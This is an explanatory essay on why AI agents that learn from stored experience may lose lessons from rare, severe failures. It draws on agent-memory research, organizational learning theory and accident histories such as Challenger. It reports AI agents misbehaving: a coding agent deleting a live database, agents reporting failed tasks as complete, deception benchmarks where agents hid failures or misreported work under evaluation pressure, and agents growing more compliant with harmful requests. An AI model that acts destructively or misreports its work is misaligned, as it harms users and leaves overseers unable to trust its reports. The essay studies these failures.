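# Why agents that learn from their own successes may discard rare-failure lessons

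## How AI agents learn from experience, and where a lesson can be lost

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, so it can run code, browse websites or change files as well as write replies. An experience-accumulating agent also stores records or lessons from past tasks and uses them in later ones. Developers now build many agents this way. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and reusable skills among the forms this experience takes. The method often works, because most tasks resemble earlier ones, but it may work badly where one experience matters far more than all the others. Research on organizations gives a reason to expect this. Organizations that learn from results tend to overlook the long run, the larger picture and failures, a tendency that the organization theorists Daniel Levinthal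 and James March called the myopia of learning.

Suppose a coding agent deletes unused storage volumes from a company's test system every night. On the thirtieth night, it deleted a volume that the live customer database also used, and the company lost a day of orders. Afterwards, the agent wrote itself a warning to check whether the live system uses a volume before deleting it. The 370 runs since then have gone well. Will the agent still have that warning on night 401, and will it act on it?

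This agent is invented, but the damage is realistic. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider on April 24, 2026. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Memory becomes the issue only after such an accident, when the agent goes back to work and hundreds of uneventful tasks follow.

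### The learning loop

An agent that learns from experience repeats four steps. First, it attempts a task, which produces a trajectory, the full record of its observations, its actions and the result. Second, a judge decides how the attempt went. The judge may be a test program or a person, but in several well-known systems it is a language model that reads the trajectory. Third, the agent uses the trajectory and the verdict to write an entry in its memory bank, an external store of trajectories or written lessons. Fourth, when the next task arrives, the agent searches the memory bank for entries that look relevant and adds them to the model's input.

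Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, put the loop into symbols. A trajectory τ and its feedback r yield one entry E, and the memory bank is the set of all entries, M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. For a new task x, the agent retrieves a subset of the bank, M(x). The model then produces its output y from the task and the retrieved entries together:

y = π([x; M(x)])

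Here π is the language model, and the square brackets mean that the task and the entries appear side by side in its input. A lesson stored in M can influence a task only if it is also in M(x). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent retrieved three entries at each step. If the storage agent did the same with a bank of 400 entries, it would act without the other 397.

The memory bank may be fixed before the agent starts work (the offline setting) or keep growing during use (the online setting). Only an online agent can learn from its own accidents after deployment.

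Entries also differ in form. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw experience from condensed experience. Raw experience is a detailed trace of a successful trajectory, which the agent can imitate step by step. Condensed experience is a summary or rule drawn from a success or a failure. Under this division, a rare-failure lesson, meaning a stored warning or rule about a rare but very damaging failure, has to be a condensed entry.

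### Memory banks and changed weights

In the formula above, the weights of the model π (the numbers adjusted in training) never change. M stores everything the agent learns, usually as text that a person can read, search and correct. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls such agents nonparametric and contrasts them with parametric agents, which update the model's weights during use, for instance through reinforcement learning.

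If the storage agent keeps its lessons in a memory bank, an engineer can check whether the bank still holds the warning about shared volumes, but nobody can search a model's weights that way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes memory in weights as opaque to inspection, attribution and deletion, and adds that large-scale editing of weights causes interference between old and new material. An agent that learns through its weights may therefore lose a lesson without anyone deleting it, and the loss may go unnoticed until the rare situation recurs.

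Some systems combine external memory with weight updates. *ENGRAM* (2026) moves experience from an external memory into the weights and can then remove the stored record. Before removing it, the system compares the updated model without retrieval to the original model with retrieval. If the tasks in such a comparison don't include the dangerous situation that a rare-failure lesson covers, the updated model can pass even if it has lost the lesson.

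### Four systems with a memory bank

Four designs come up again and again in the research on failure lessons:

- Reflexion makes an agent write a short reflection on a failed attempt and then try the same task again with the reflection in its input. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, presented it as a way to learn from trial and error without retraining the model.
- Agent Workflow Memory, or AWM, extracts reusable routines from completed web tasks, such as how to find a place on a map by its name. The system comes from Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*.
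- ReasoningBank turns each trajectory into at most three short strategies or warnings. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, give each one a title, a one-sentence description and a content field.
- ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, maintains a "playbook" of separate bullet points. In the design of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, one component attempts tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts and a third edits the playbook.

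Of these four, only AWM stores successes alone. When it runs online, it adds a routine to memory only if a language model judges the trajectory successful. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) states that AWM has no mechanism for extracting lessons from failures. Ouyang and colleagues group AWM with Synapse, an earlier system that gives the agent past trajectories as examples. Reflexion relies more on failures, because a failed attempt prompts each reflection. ReasoningBank and ACE draw lessons from both successes and failures.

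### Frequency and severity

For these agents, a rare failure is one that is both infrequent and severe. If the storage agent misnames a log file once in 400 runs, forgetting the lesson wastes a minute of somebody's time, and a memory bank that drops it is probably working as it should. Damaging the live database every tenth night would be severe but too frequent to count, because the agent would gather new evidence of the danger faster than it could forget it.

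Multiplying a failure's frequency by its severity gives the average loss per task, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter the failure and learn from it. Suppose one failure wastes an hour of work and happens in one task out of 10, while another wastes 1,000 hours and happens in one task out of 10,000. Both waste an average of a tenth of an hour per task. Over 100 tasks, however, an agent will encounter the first failure about ten times and has a 99% chance of never encountering the second.

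Memory rules can also account for frequency but ignore severity. A rule that deletes seldom-used entries ignores how much harm they could prevent. A judge that answers only "success" or "failure" gives a ruined database and a misnamed file the same label. Likewise, a study that makes failures rarer but not more severe tests only the frequency half of the definition.

### Five points of loss

A lesson from a rare failure can be lost at five points in the learning loop. First, the failure may never occur in the agent's experience. Second, the agent may label the failure a success, or a filter may drop it. Third, a rewrite or deletion may remove the lesson from memory. Fourth, the lesson may stay in memory, but the agent may not retrieve or follow it. Fifth, many success records may outweigh the lesson.

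#### The failure never occurs

The storage agent had an accident to learn from, but an identical agent at another company might not. If a failure has probability p in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through n tasks without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, about two agents in three will complete 400 runs without seeing it. Those agents have no lesson to store, so better storage would not help them. Their clean records are also limited evidence of safety, because at the usual 95% confidence level, 400 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, or an average of three failures in every 400 runs.

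#### The agent records a success, or nothing

Damage often falls outside the information the judge receives. The judge in ReasoningBank sees the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, and decides whether the agent completed the task. By that standard, the storage agent's thirtieth night could pass as a success, because the request was to delete the unused volumes and the volumes were gone. The company might notice the missing orders only hours later, after the agent had written its entry. Judges also make ordinary mistakes. When Ouyang and colleagues checked one against known results on shopping tasks, it was right 72.7% of the time.

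An agent's own reports can also be unreliable. Xu and colleagues changed tools without notice. In one case, a calendar service accepted an outdated command but stored the event without its participants. Across changes of this kind, with full documentation available, agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. The experiment was not designed to make these failures rare or severe, but it shows how a failure can be recorded as a success. A near miss, an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, often because of luck, is even harder to catch because its result really was a success.

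Correctly labeling a failure does not help if the system then discards it, as AWM does. The precaution might still survive if the storage agent checks every volume after its accident, because its later successes will include the check and a routine built from them could keep it. Xu and colleagues found that agents do copy a checking step along with the rest of an earlier procedure. But the agent would have no record of why it checks, so its memory would contain no reason to keep the check when dropping it would save time.

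#### A rewrite or a deletion removes the lesson

Developers compress memory banks because the banks grow and long inputs cost money. Consolidation rewrites many trajectories into a few general lessons. AWM, for example, has the model replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name, so that a shopping routine can be reused. A similar edit to the storage agent's warning could turn "check whether the live database uses this volume" into "check volumes carefully", which is true but nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues use the term brevity bias for the pull towards short, generic instructions, which they say omit common failure modes, among other things. Repeated rewriting can lose even more. In one of their cases, a model that rewrote its whole memory at every step cut it from 18,282 tokens (fragments of words) to 122 in a single step. ACE avoids full rewrites by editing bullet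 points one at a time.

Pruning deletes entries by a rule such as age, frequency of use or measured usefulness. Reflexion keeps only the most recent reflections, usually one to three. That limit suits an agent retrying one task, but a nightly job that wrote a reflection after each run would lose the warning from night 30 by night 33. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, warns that deleting the least recently used entries can also remove knowledge that an agent seldom consults but needs for a correct decision. Rare-failure lessons almost always fit that description because they apply only when the rare situation comes up.

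#### The agent does not retrieve the lesson, or does not follow it

ReasoningBank adds new entries without deleting old ones. By default, it retrieves lessons from only one past experience, the one whose task description most resembles the new request. This works poorly for the storage agent because all 400 nights began with nearly the same request and only one produced the warning. If the search cannot distinguish between the requests, the warning has one chance in 400 of reaching the model. The warning would be no more likely to reach the model if the same danger arose in a job with a different description, such as moving a database, because the system matches task descriptions rather than hazards.

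Time may make this worse. In *BenchTrace* (2026), a test of how well agents use past failures, most methods avoided an earlier failure less often after ten intervening episodes than after one. The test did not vary how much damage the failure had done.

Agents may also ignore a lesson after retrieving it. In their study of faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues altered the contents of agents' memories and found that agents depended on raw experience but often disregarded condensed experience, even when it was the only experience available. They did not single out warnings about rare or costly failures, but their finding suggests that agents may ignore these too, because the raw experience in these systems consists of successes, while lessons from failures are stored in condensed form.

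#### Success records outweigh the lesson

Suppose that the search does return the warning, along with two records of nights when the agent deleted volumes and nothing went wrong. Both records are accurate and harmless, but they only show the agent going ahead, never stopping. In their study of safety risks, Zhao and colleagues found that agents with experience from harmless tasks alone became more likely to carry out harmful requests, which they attribute to such experience reinforcing acting over refusing. The study tested harmful requests rather than accidents in routine work, and it did not vary how rare or severe failures were. If the same effect occurs in routine work, however, every uneventful night adds to it, while the warning from night 30 remains a single entry.

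## What organizational theory predicts

The idea that a run of successes can hide a danger comes from research on organizations. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argued that the habits that make learning work also limit what organizations can learn. They drew on earlier studies and simple models rather than new data, so their claims are best read as predictions.

### Simplification and specialization

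Experience is hard to learn from when many things change at once. If a company changes its prices, its advertising and its factory in the same month, nobody can tell which change affected profits. Organizations simplify the problem by splitting the work into departments, letting each department judge its own results, and sorting those results into successes and failures. A marketing department can then test marketing ideas while ignoring their effect on production.

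The storage agent from the previous section works under a similar arrangement because another team runs the customer database. This separation makes the nightly deletion easy to learn but hides the damage. Levinthal and March describe this trade-off. When the parts of an organization are tightly connected, a problem in one soon shows up in others, so people notice it quickly but struggle to find the cause. Looser connections make causes easier to find, but few people outside a department learn that anything went wrong there.

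Organizations also specialize. When one part adapts to a problem, the others no longer need to, so that part gets better at adapting while the others get worse. Levinthal and March give the example of a defense manufacturer that responds to a shrinking US military budget by selling abroad. The operating managers have solved the immediate problem, so their superiors have less reason to rethink the company's strategy. Similarly, an agent that works around a badly labeled volume without reporting it could give the engineers who should fix the labels less reason to do so.

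### Three forms of myopia

Levinthal and March accept that simplification and specialization raise performance on average. Their concern is with what learners stop noticing as a result.

Learning from success can lead an organization to neglect the long run. Ford became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to shut its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. The same shortsightedness affects which knowledge an organization acquires. Some knowledge takes too long to acquire once a crisis has begun, so an organization has to build it up in advance, without knowing exactly what it will need. Knowledge with an immediate use is much easier to justify, which puts lessons from rare failures at a disadvantage.

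Learners also neglect the larger picture, because they respond mainly to effects close to them. A company that tries something new bears the cost and the risk, while its competitors can copy whatever works. Each company therefore does better by letting others experiment, so the industry experiments too little. Lessons from accidents have a similar problem. The storage agent's company lost a day of orders before it learned its lesson. Any other company with the same agent could use that lesson without suffering the same loss, but only if it heard about it.

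The remaining form of myopia is the neglect of failures. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of the Olympics that draws on the same theory, says this neglect produces an organizational history that underrepresents failures.

### How learners come to overlook failures

The argument is that as people get better at something, they fail less often and spend more of their time on the things they do well, so their record fills with successes. That record is a poor guide to other kinds of work, and people who rely on it there will expect to succeed more often than they do. This can happen even when they reason well about the record, because the record itself is lopsided.

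Confidence adds to the problem. People who trust their skills begin to draw lessons from the results they expect before they see the actual ones, and they interpret unclear results favorably. Levinthal and March also cite research showing that people tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on luck. After a long run of successes, someone who thinks this way will underestimate the risk of the next attempt.

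Major nuclear disasters are so rare that most safety engineers never experience one, whether their precautions are good or bad. Levinthal and March conclude that most of these engineers probably overestimate their ability to prevent disaster. They also predict that scientists probably underestimate their chances of making a major discovery, because most never make one. In both cases, people underestimate how likely the rare event is. The paper did not survey engineers or scientists, and accident studies provide a better test. March, Sproull and Tamuz had already asked in 1991 how organizations can learn from events they have experienced once or never.

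Promotion then filters the record again. If every result depends partly on ability and partly on luck, the people with the best results will, on average, have had better luck than they can expect in future. Organizations promote those people and demote or remove the others, so the managers who set the rules have seen fewer failures than the work normally produces. Levinthal and March call this under-sampling failure.

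"The Myopia of Learning" (Levinthal and March, 1993) does not treat overconfidence as purely harmful. Overconfident people attempt things that a realistic person would avoid, and a few of those attempts benefit everybody. The paper recommends continuing to improve how organizations learn but expecting less from learning.

### Why precautions lose to routine work

March had described a related pressure two years earlier in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploitation, using and refining what an organization already knows, from exploration, searching for something new. Exploitation pays off sooner, more reliably and closer to the people who do the work. An organization that puts its effort into whatever has paid off will therefore favor exploitation, get better at it, and find exploration even less attractive. March concluded that this kind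 of learning is likely to work in the short run but be self-destructive in the long run.

March had research and new markets in mind when he wrote about exploration. A safety check has the same disadvantages, although it isn't quite exploration in his sense. The storage agent spends resources on its check every night, while the benefit is uncertain, may be years away and goes mostly to the team that runs the database. A developer who looks only at recent results has good reason to drop the check.

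### The hot stove effect

The arguments so far predict too little caution, but Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, predicted that learners would be too cautious. They described the hot stove effect, in which learners stop gathering evidence about whatever they avoid, so a first impression that is too harsh may never improve.

*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of the later research, illustrates the effect with restaurants. Someone who has one good meal at a bad restaurant goes back and soon finds out that it is bad, but someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant stays away and never finds out that the meal was unusual. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, which further experience tends to correct.

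After its accident, the storage agent might write itself a rule never to delete anything. Storage bills would rise, but the agent would gather no further evidence about whether deletion is usually safe, so its own experience would not correct the rule.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that this happens even if a learner only tries an option less often, without avoiding it completely. In one example, an option's results average zero in the long run. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

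- If the first two results average +1, ten more results dilute them, and the final average will be about 2/12, or 0.17.
- If the first two results average −1, one more result barely dilutes them, and the final average will be about −2/3.

Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts affect learners' estimates more. When the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate. The bias fades as learners gather more results. Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, who account for how little evidence they have. Their estimates are right on average, but most of these learners still underestimate the option.

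According to Denrell and March, the bias shrinks when learning is slower or less precise, or when recall is less reliable, because learners then return to options that once went badly. But they also persist longer with options that really are bad. So an agent that forgets its accidents will lose useful precautions against rare failures along with needless ones.

### A worked example with both errors

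The two theories seem to contradict each other, but they can describe different learners facing the same risk. Suppose that an action gains 1 point with probability 0.99 and loses 200 points with probability 0.01. Its expected value is:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

An agent that knew the odds would never take the action. In this example, many separate agents can each try it up to 50 times, without sharing their records. Each agent averages its own results and stops if the average falls below zero.

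An agent has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, chance of avoiding the loss in 50 attempts. Those that do have seen only gains, so they value the action at +1 and keep taking it. As Levinthal and March would predict, they are overconfident even though they have read their records correctly. The other 39.5% have suffered the loss. Even if it comes on the 50th attempt, after 49 gains, the agent's average is (49 − 200)/50, or −3.02. All of these agents therefore stop taking the action and learn nothing more about it.

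With a loss of 200, the agents that stopped were right. If the loss is 50 instead, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49, so the action is worth taking. The agents still split in the same proportions, because a loss at any point in the first 50 attempts still pushes the average below zero. This time the agents that stopped were wrong, and the hot stove effect is that they won't find out, because they no longer take the action.

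| After 50 attempts | Share of agents | Average in the agent's record | Decision | If the loss is 200 | If the loss is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss yet | 60.5% | +1 | Carry on | Wrong | Right |
| Has had a loss | 39.5% | Below 0 | Stop | Right | Wrong |

Both errors can appear in one group. With the loss of 200, the agents' estimates average about −7.2, which is far too low, because an agent that loses on its first attempt values the action at −200. Yet most of the agents value it at +1, which is too high.

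*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), also by Denrell, gives a general version of this result. When a gamble's outcomes are spread symmetrically around their average, learners who avoid what went badly can come to prefer a sure thing with the same expected value, even if they learn optimally. When the gamble has rare, large losses, they can come to prefer the gamble. Jaspersen and Peter (2017), in *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk*, found a similar tendency in simulations, where agents that learned from experience slightly favored options with more downside risk in the long run.

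The overconfident majority grows as the failure becomes rarer. If the probability of the loss falls to 0.001 and its size rises to 2,000, the expected value is still about −1, but 95% of agents will now get through 50 attempts without a loss.

A long run of successes can also weaken the effect of the first loss. In the original example, an agent that gained 1 point 201 times before its first loss would still have a positive average afterwards, so it would continue. About 13% of agents would reach 201 gains without a loss if they continued past 50 attempts.

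Slow learning can do the same much earlier. *Cautious Exploitation* reports simulations of organizations that choose repeatedly among many options with noisy results. The organizations did well in a wide variety of settings when they revised their beliefs slowly and mostly chose the option they rated highest. Slow revision is sensible when the bad result is one disappointing quarter of sales. But suppose an agent values the action in the example at +1 and gives each new result a weight of 0.4%. After losing 200 points, it would still value the action at 0.996 × 1 − 0.004 × 200, or about 0.2, and would try it again.

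### Choosing lessons by average score

An agent can lose a lesson it has already learned when someone else decides what to keep. A developer might compare two versions of a memory bank and keep the one with the higher average score, much as organizations promote people with good results.

Suppose a lesson makes the agent run an extra check. The check lowers the score by 0.01 points on every task and prevents a failure that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 tasks. If the scoring deducts 1 point for this failure, as for any other, the lesson prevents an average loss of 0.001 points per task, a tenth of what the check deducts. A developer who trusts the score will delete the lesson. But if the failure really does as much harm as losing 100 points, the lesson prevents an average loss of 0.1 points per task, ten times what the check deducts. The lesson is worth keeping whenever the failure does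 as much harm as losing more than 10 points.

Even if the developer sets the right penalty for the failure, the evaluation may not include it. A failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of occurring in an evaluation of 50 tasks. The other 95% of the time, the lesson lowers the score with no visible benefit. The developer would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

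Keeping only the best of many agents makes the problem worse. A developer might test 1,000 agents, half of them with the lesson, on 50 tasks each, worth 1 point per task. The 500 agents with the lesson would all average 0.99, while about 476 of the 500 without it would encounter no failure and average 1.00. If the developer kept the top 100, none would have the lesson. Real scores are noisier, so some agents with the lesson would be kept, but the check would still lower their scores.

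Selection can also favor caution. In Jaspersen and Peter's simulations, competition between agents led to strong aversion to downside risk in the long run. The example suggests that a long test would usually favor careful agents if it counts the full loss from each failure. Over 3,000 tasks, a careful agent loses 30 points to the check, while an agent that skips it can expect to lose 300 points to three failures.

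### How far the comparison with agents holds

Levinthal and March wrote about people in organizations. Their argument may apply less strongly to AI agents, because copies of an agent can share records, software can keep exact logs, and an agent has no career to protect.

There is some evidence that comparing agents with human firms is still useful. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) ran simulated firms of language-model agents through fifty years of technological change. The firms noticed distant opportunities but committed to those close to what they already did well. They also became timid when the evaluation weighed losses heavily, and followed routines drawn from their experience. All of these are known patterns in human firms. The study examined long-run strategy rather than rare accidents. It also warns that a model may already contain information about how the history turned out, so rising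 scores do not prove that a firm has learned.

#### Pooled records

A thousand copies of an agent will together encounter a rare failure a thousand times as often as a single agent, which may never encounter it. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes a shared repository where different agents store and retrieve trajectories. Suppose that 1,000 copies each take the action from the first example once, with its rare loss of 200, and pool the results. They will record about ten losses, and the pooled average will be negative about 97% of the time. When agents learned separately, 60% had not discovered the loss after 50 attempts each.

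If the agents pool their records and use the average, the prediction that most learners will be overconfident therefore doesn't hold for this failure, but it still holds for rarer ones. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, 1,000 copies that complete 50 tasks each have, together, about a 5% chance of seeing it.

Pooling also helps only if the evidence reaches the agent. An agent that retrieves three of the pooled records at random has about a 3% chance of seeing a loss. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) notes that when users share experience, redundant contributions can compete for limited retrieval slots. Its system refines and merges contributions before they enter the shared pool, which could help with rare failures if the merged lesson includes how often the action fails and how much damage it does. A shared lesson may also not fit the agent that receives it. *MemCo*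 (2026) points out that the value of shared experience can depend on the receiving environment. A warning about shared volumes, for example, is of little use at a company where every database has its own storage.

Pooling should reduce the hot stove effect as long as some copies keep trying the option that others avoid. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that people take more risks when they can see what their rejected options would have yielded. But if every copy acts on the same pool, they may all stop together. Suppose 20 copies try the version of the action that can lose 50 points, which is still worth taking. There is an 18% chance that at least one copy suffers the loss on its first attempt. If that happens, the pooled average turns negative and all 20 copies give up the action.

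Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this kind of problem a collective hot stove effect. If people avoid products with poor ratings, an undeservedly poor rating attracts few new reviews to correct it. The researchers tested this in an online experiment and with more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. They studied errors in ratings, not rare disasters.

A simulation in March's 1991 paper suggests another drawback of pooling. Fifty individuals hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, and their organization has an official view of each. Individuals adopt the official views over time, while the organization learns from individuals who know more than it does. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. Organizations end up knowing the most when they learn quickly from individuals who are slow to adopt the official views, because those individuals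 disagree for longer.

Copies of one model that share one memory bank are close to the opposite case. They start out alike and can all read a new entry at once. If that entry wrongly calls an action safe, few copies will behave differently and produce evidence against it. March's model does not include rare or costly events, so it is uncertain how much this lack of variety matters for them.

#### Exact logs

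Levinthal and March list memory problems, conflict, staff turnover and decentralization among the reasons that organizations lose lessons. An agent's logs can preserve a record of what it did even if staff leave or forget. If the company discovered the missing orders a week after the storage agent's accident, an engineer could find the exact command in the log and relabel the run as a failure. Predictions that depend on fading or distorted memories apply less strongly to agents, provided that somebody keeps the logs and goes back to them.

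The central argument about overlooked failures still holds for agents, because even a perfect log contains no record of a failure that has not happened. Levinthal and March also argued that confidence grows as successes accumulate, but they based that claim on human psychology, so it needs separate experiments on agents.

#### Careers and incentives

People in organizations also shape the record to avoid blame and to look good. Agents can misreport their failures too, even though they have no salary or promotion at stake. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks under conditions that interfered with the work, and found widespread deception across all of them. Agents hid failures and claimed to have completed operations they had not performed, although no user had encouraged them to deceive.

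Incentives can also come from the instructions. In a coding task from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, the instructions warned of an immediate evaluation penalty if the agent honestly reported that the code was unmodified, and the agent gave a misleading report. *MiniCorp* (2026), which describes a company run by language-model agents, also reports evasive behavior that was not part of the agents' assigned roles.

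These studies show that agents give misleading reports even though they have no careers to protect, so this prediction still stands. However, the studies cover failures and evasion in general, and do not show whether agents are more or less honest about rare or severe failures.

#### Who chooses what an agent keeps

Employees who lived through an accident may remember it even if their company never files a report. An agent that relies on a memory bank, by contrast, can use only the entries that a person or a rule has kept.

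That rule may work poorly for specialized lessons. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) discusses a system in which agents share a single pool of experience and global criteria determine each entry's score. It argues that this scoring limits how well the shared memory generalizes. A warning that matters in one task out of 1,000 would probably score low under any criterion that averages over all tasks.

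The prediction about selection therefore carries over to agents most directly. It requires only that somebody keeps what has scored well, not that agents share any human bias. Selection can also happen much more often among agents than in a company. A pruning rule that ran after every task would have 370 chances to delete the storage agent's warning between the accident and night 401.

On the other hand, a developer can change a scoring rule much more easily than a company can change how it promotes people. An engineer could protect the warning from deletion or count the full harm from the failure. But such safeguards can go too far. One simulated firm in *Frontier Autolab* had a critic, a component that reviewed its decisions using strict numerical thresholds, and over fifty simulated years the critic left the firm unable to act.

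## What accident records show about organizations

Levinthal and March predicted that long runs of success would lead organizations to overlook rare dangers. Researchers can use accident records to check this by comparing what an organization did before a disaster with what it did afterwards. The records partly support the prediction, since organizations often disregard warnings that came without serious harm. But there is also evidence that organizations learn from disasters, at least for a few years.

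### How damaged seals became evidence of safety

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of the booster rockets. As Hond recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned before the launch that cold weather put the O-rings at risk, but NASA went ahead.

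Engineers had been finding eroded O-rings for years. The design allowed for no erosion, so every damaged seal was a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the warnings came to seem harmless:

- Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage would precede one with less damage or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem.
- Some were weak. When the damage went beyond what engineers had come to accept, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur.
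- Others became routine. Damage occurred so often that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage did not threaten the flight. Vaughan calls it the normalization of deviance when people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because no disaster follows.

According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion, so concealment doesn't explain why the flights continued. NASA always stopped flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it didn't stop them to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A formal review before each launch was supposed to catch mistakes, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, and each decision to fly set a precedent for the next.

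Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe a related process, called fine-tuning, in *Challenger*. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both adjust the system as they learn from experience. For example, a manager who sees a safety margin go unused on 20 flights has a reason to trim it. Each success also makes the next one seem more likely. Starbuck and Milliken conclude that fine-tuning lowers the real chance of success and continues until something serious goes wrong.

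The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident linked NASA's confidence to its 24 earlier shuttle launches without a failure. That record was weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above about 12%.

Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear engineers who overestimate their precautions because they never see a disaster. In the Challenger case, NASA's engineers came to feel reassured even though they did see evidence of danger, because they read that evidence as a sign of safety. The storage agent could make a similar mistake if it deleted a volume minutes after the live database stopped using it, since its log would record the night as another success.

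### Why the lesson of Challenger did not last

In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and struck the wing. Foam had been coming off shuttles for years. In 2002, a piece damaged a booster on an Atlantis flight, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Vaughan recalls that a few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle program manager held up a piece of foam at a press conference, dismissed it as a probable cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

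After the Challenger accident, NASA began recording all anomalies so that engineers could follow trends, gave astronauts a part in launch decisions, and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) adds that NASA hired more safety staff and raised their status. It attributes the Columbia accident to NASA gradually forgetting the lessons of Challenger as deadlines and costs became important again.

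Vaughan's explanation involves authority and funding as well as forgetting. NASA never gave its new central safety office the direct authority the commission called for, and safety offices at its centers still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Funding rose at first but was later cut, and NASA reduced its safety staff again. The growing number of safe flights made the cuts look reasonable. Vaughan writes that it is impossible to know how much ordinary forgetting contributed. NASA still had the Challenger report, so keeping a record of the lesson wasn't enough to keep people acting on it.

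### Do organizations learn more from failure than from success?

Two shuttle accidents are too few to show how organizations usually behave. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) looked for a general pattern in rocket launches. It covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. It used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a launch failing changed with several quantities, including the organization's past successes and failures.

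Madsen and Desai found that organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, but found little significant learning from success. They estimated that after one year, organizations kept 89% of what they learned from failures and 34% of what they learned from successes. If those rates continued, knowledge from a failure would take about six years to fall by half, compared with about eight months for knowledge from a success. These figures describe how quickly past results lost their statistical connection with later ones, not what anybody remembered.

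About one rocket launch in eleven failed in this period, so an organization that made ten launches had roughly a 60% chance of at least one failure. The study therefore shows what may happen when severe failures are frequent enough to learn from, which may be why its result seems to contradict the prediction that learners neglect failures.

The result may also be partly a statistical artifact. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the standard method in this field, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. They generated random data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In the method's estimates, past failures still made later failures less likely. Statistically significant results should have appeared 5% of the time but appeared closer to half the time.

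Suppose that a rocket has a constant chance of failing, and that its launches are grouped by the number of failures before them. Each completed group is a run of successes followed by one failure, which moves the rocket into the next group. Within each of these groups, the failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so the method estimates that accumulated successes make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate has not risen, so the method offsets this apparent effect by estimating that past failures make failure less likely.

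Bennett and Snyder then analyzed records of 111,719 liver transplants in the United States. The standard method again suggested learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble the transplant records. They also used a safer method to test whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the next patients at the same center. After such a death, the next patient was, if anything, 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day, from a base of about 1%. Deaths further back had no clear effect.

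Bennett and Snyder list the rocket study among work that uses similar methods, but they don't claim to have refuted it, because its adjustments may reduce the problem. Their own test covered only the previous ten transplants, about three months at the average center, so it could miss improvements that follow a long investigation. The rocket study is therefore suggestive evidence that organizations learn more from failures than from successes. The retention figures should be read with the same caution because they come from an extended version of the same model.

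### How long organizations stay careful

Coal mining provides a closer test of rare failures. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. On average, an individual mine would have a fatal accident only once in about 250 years.

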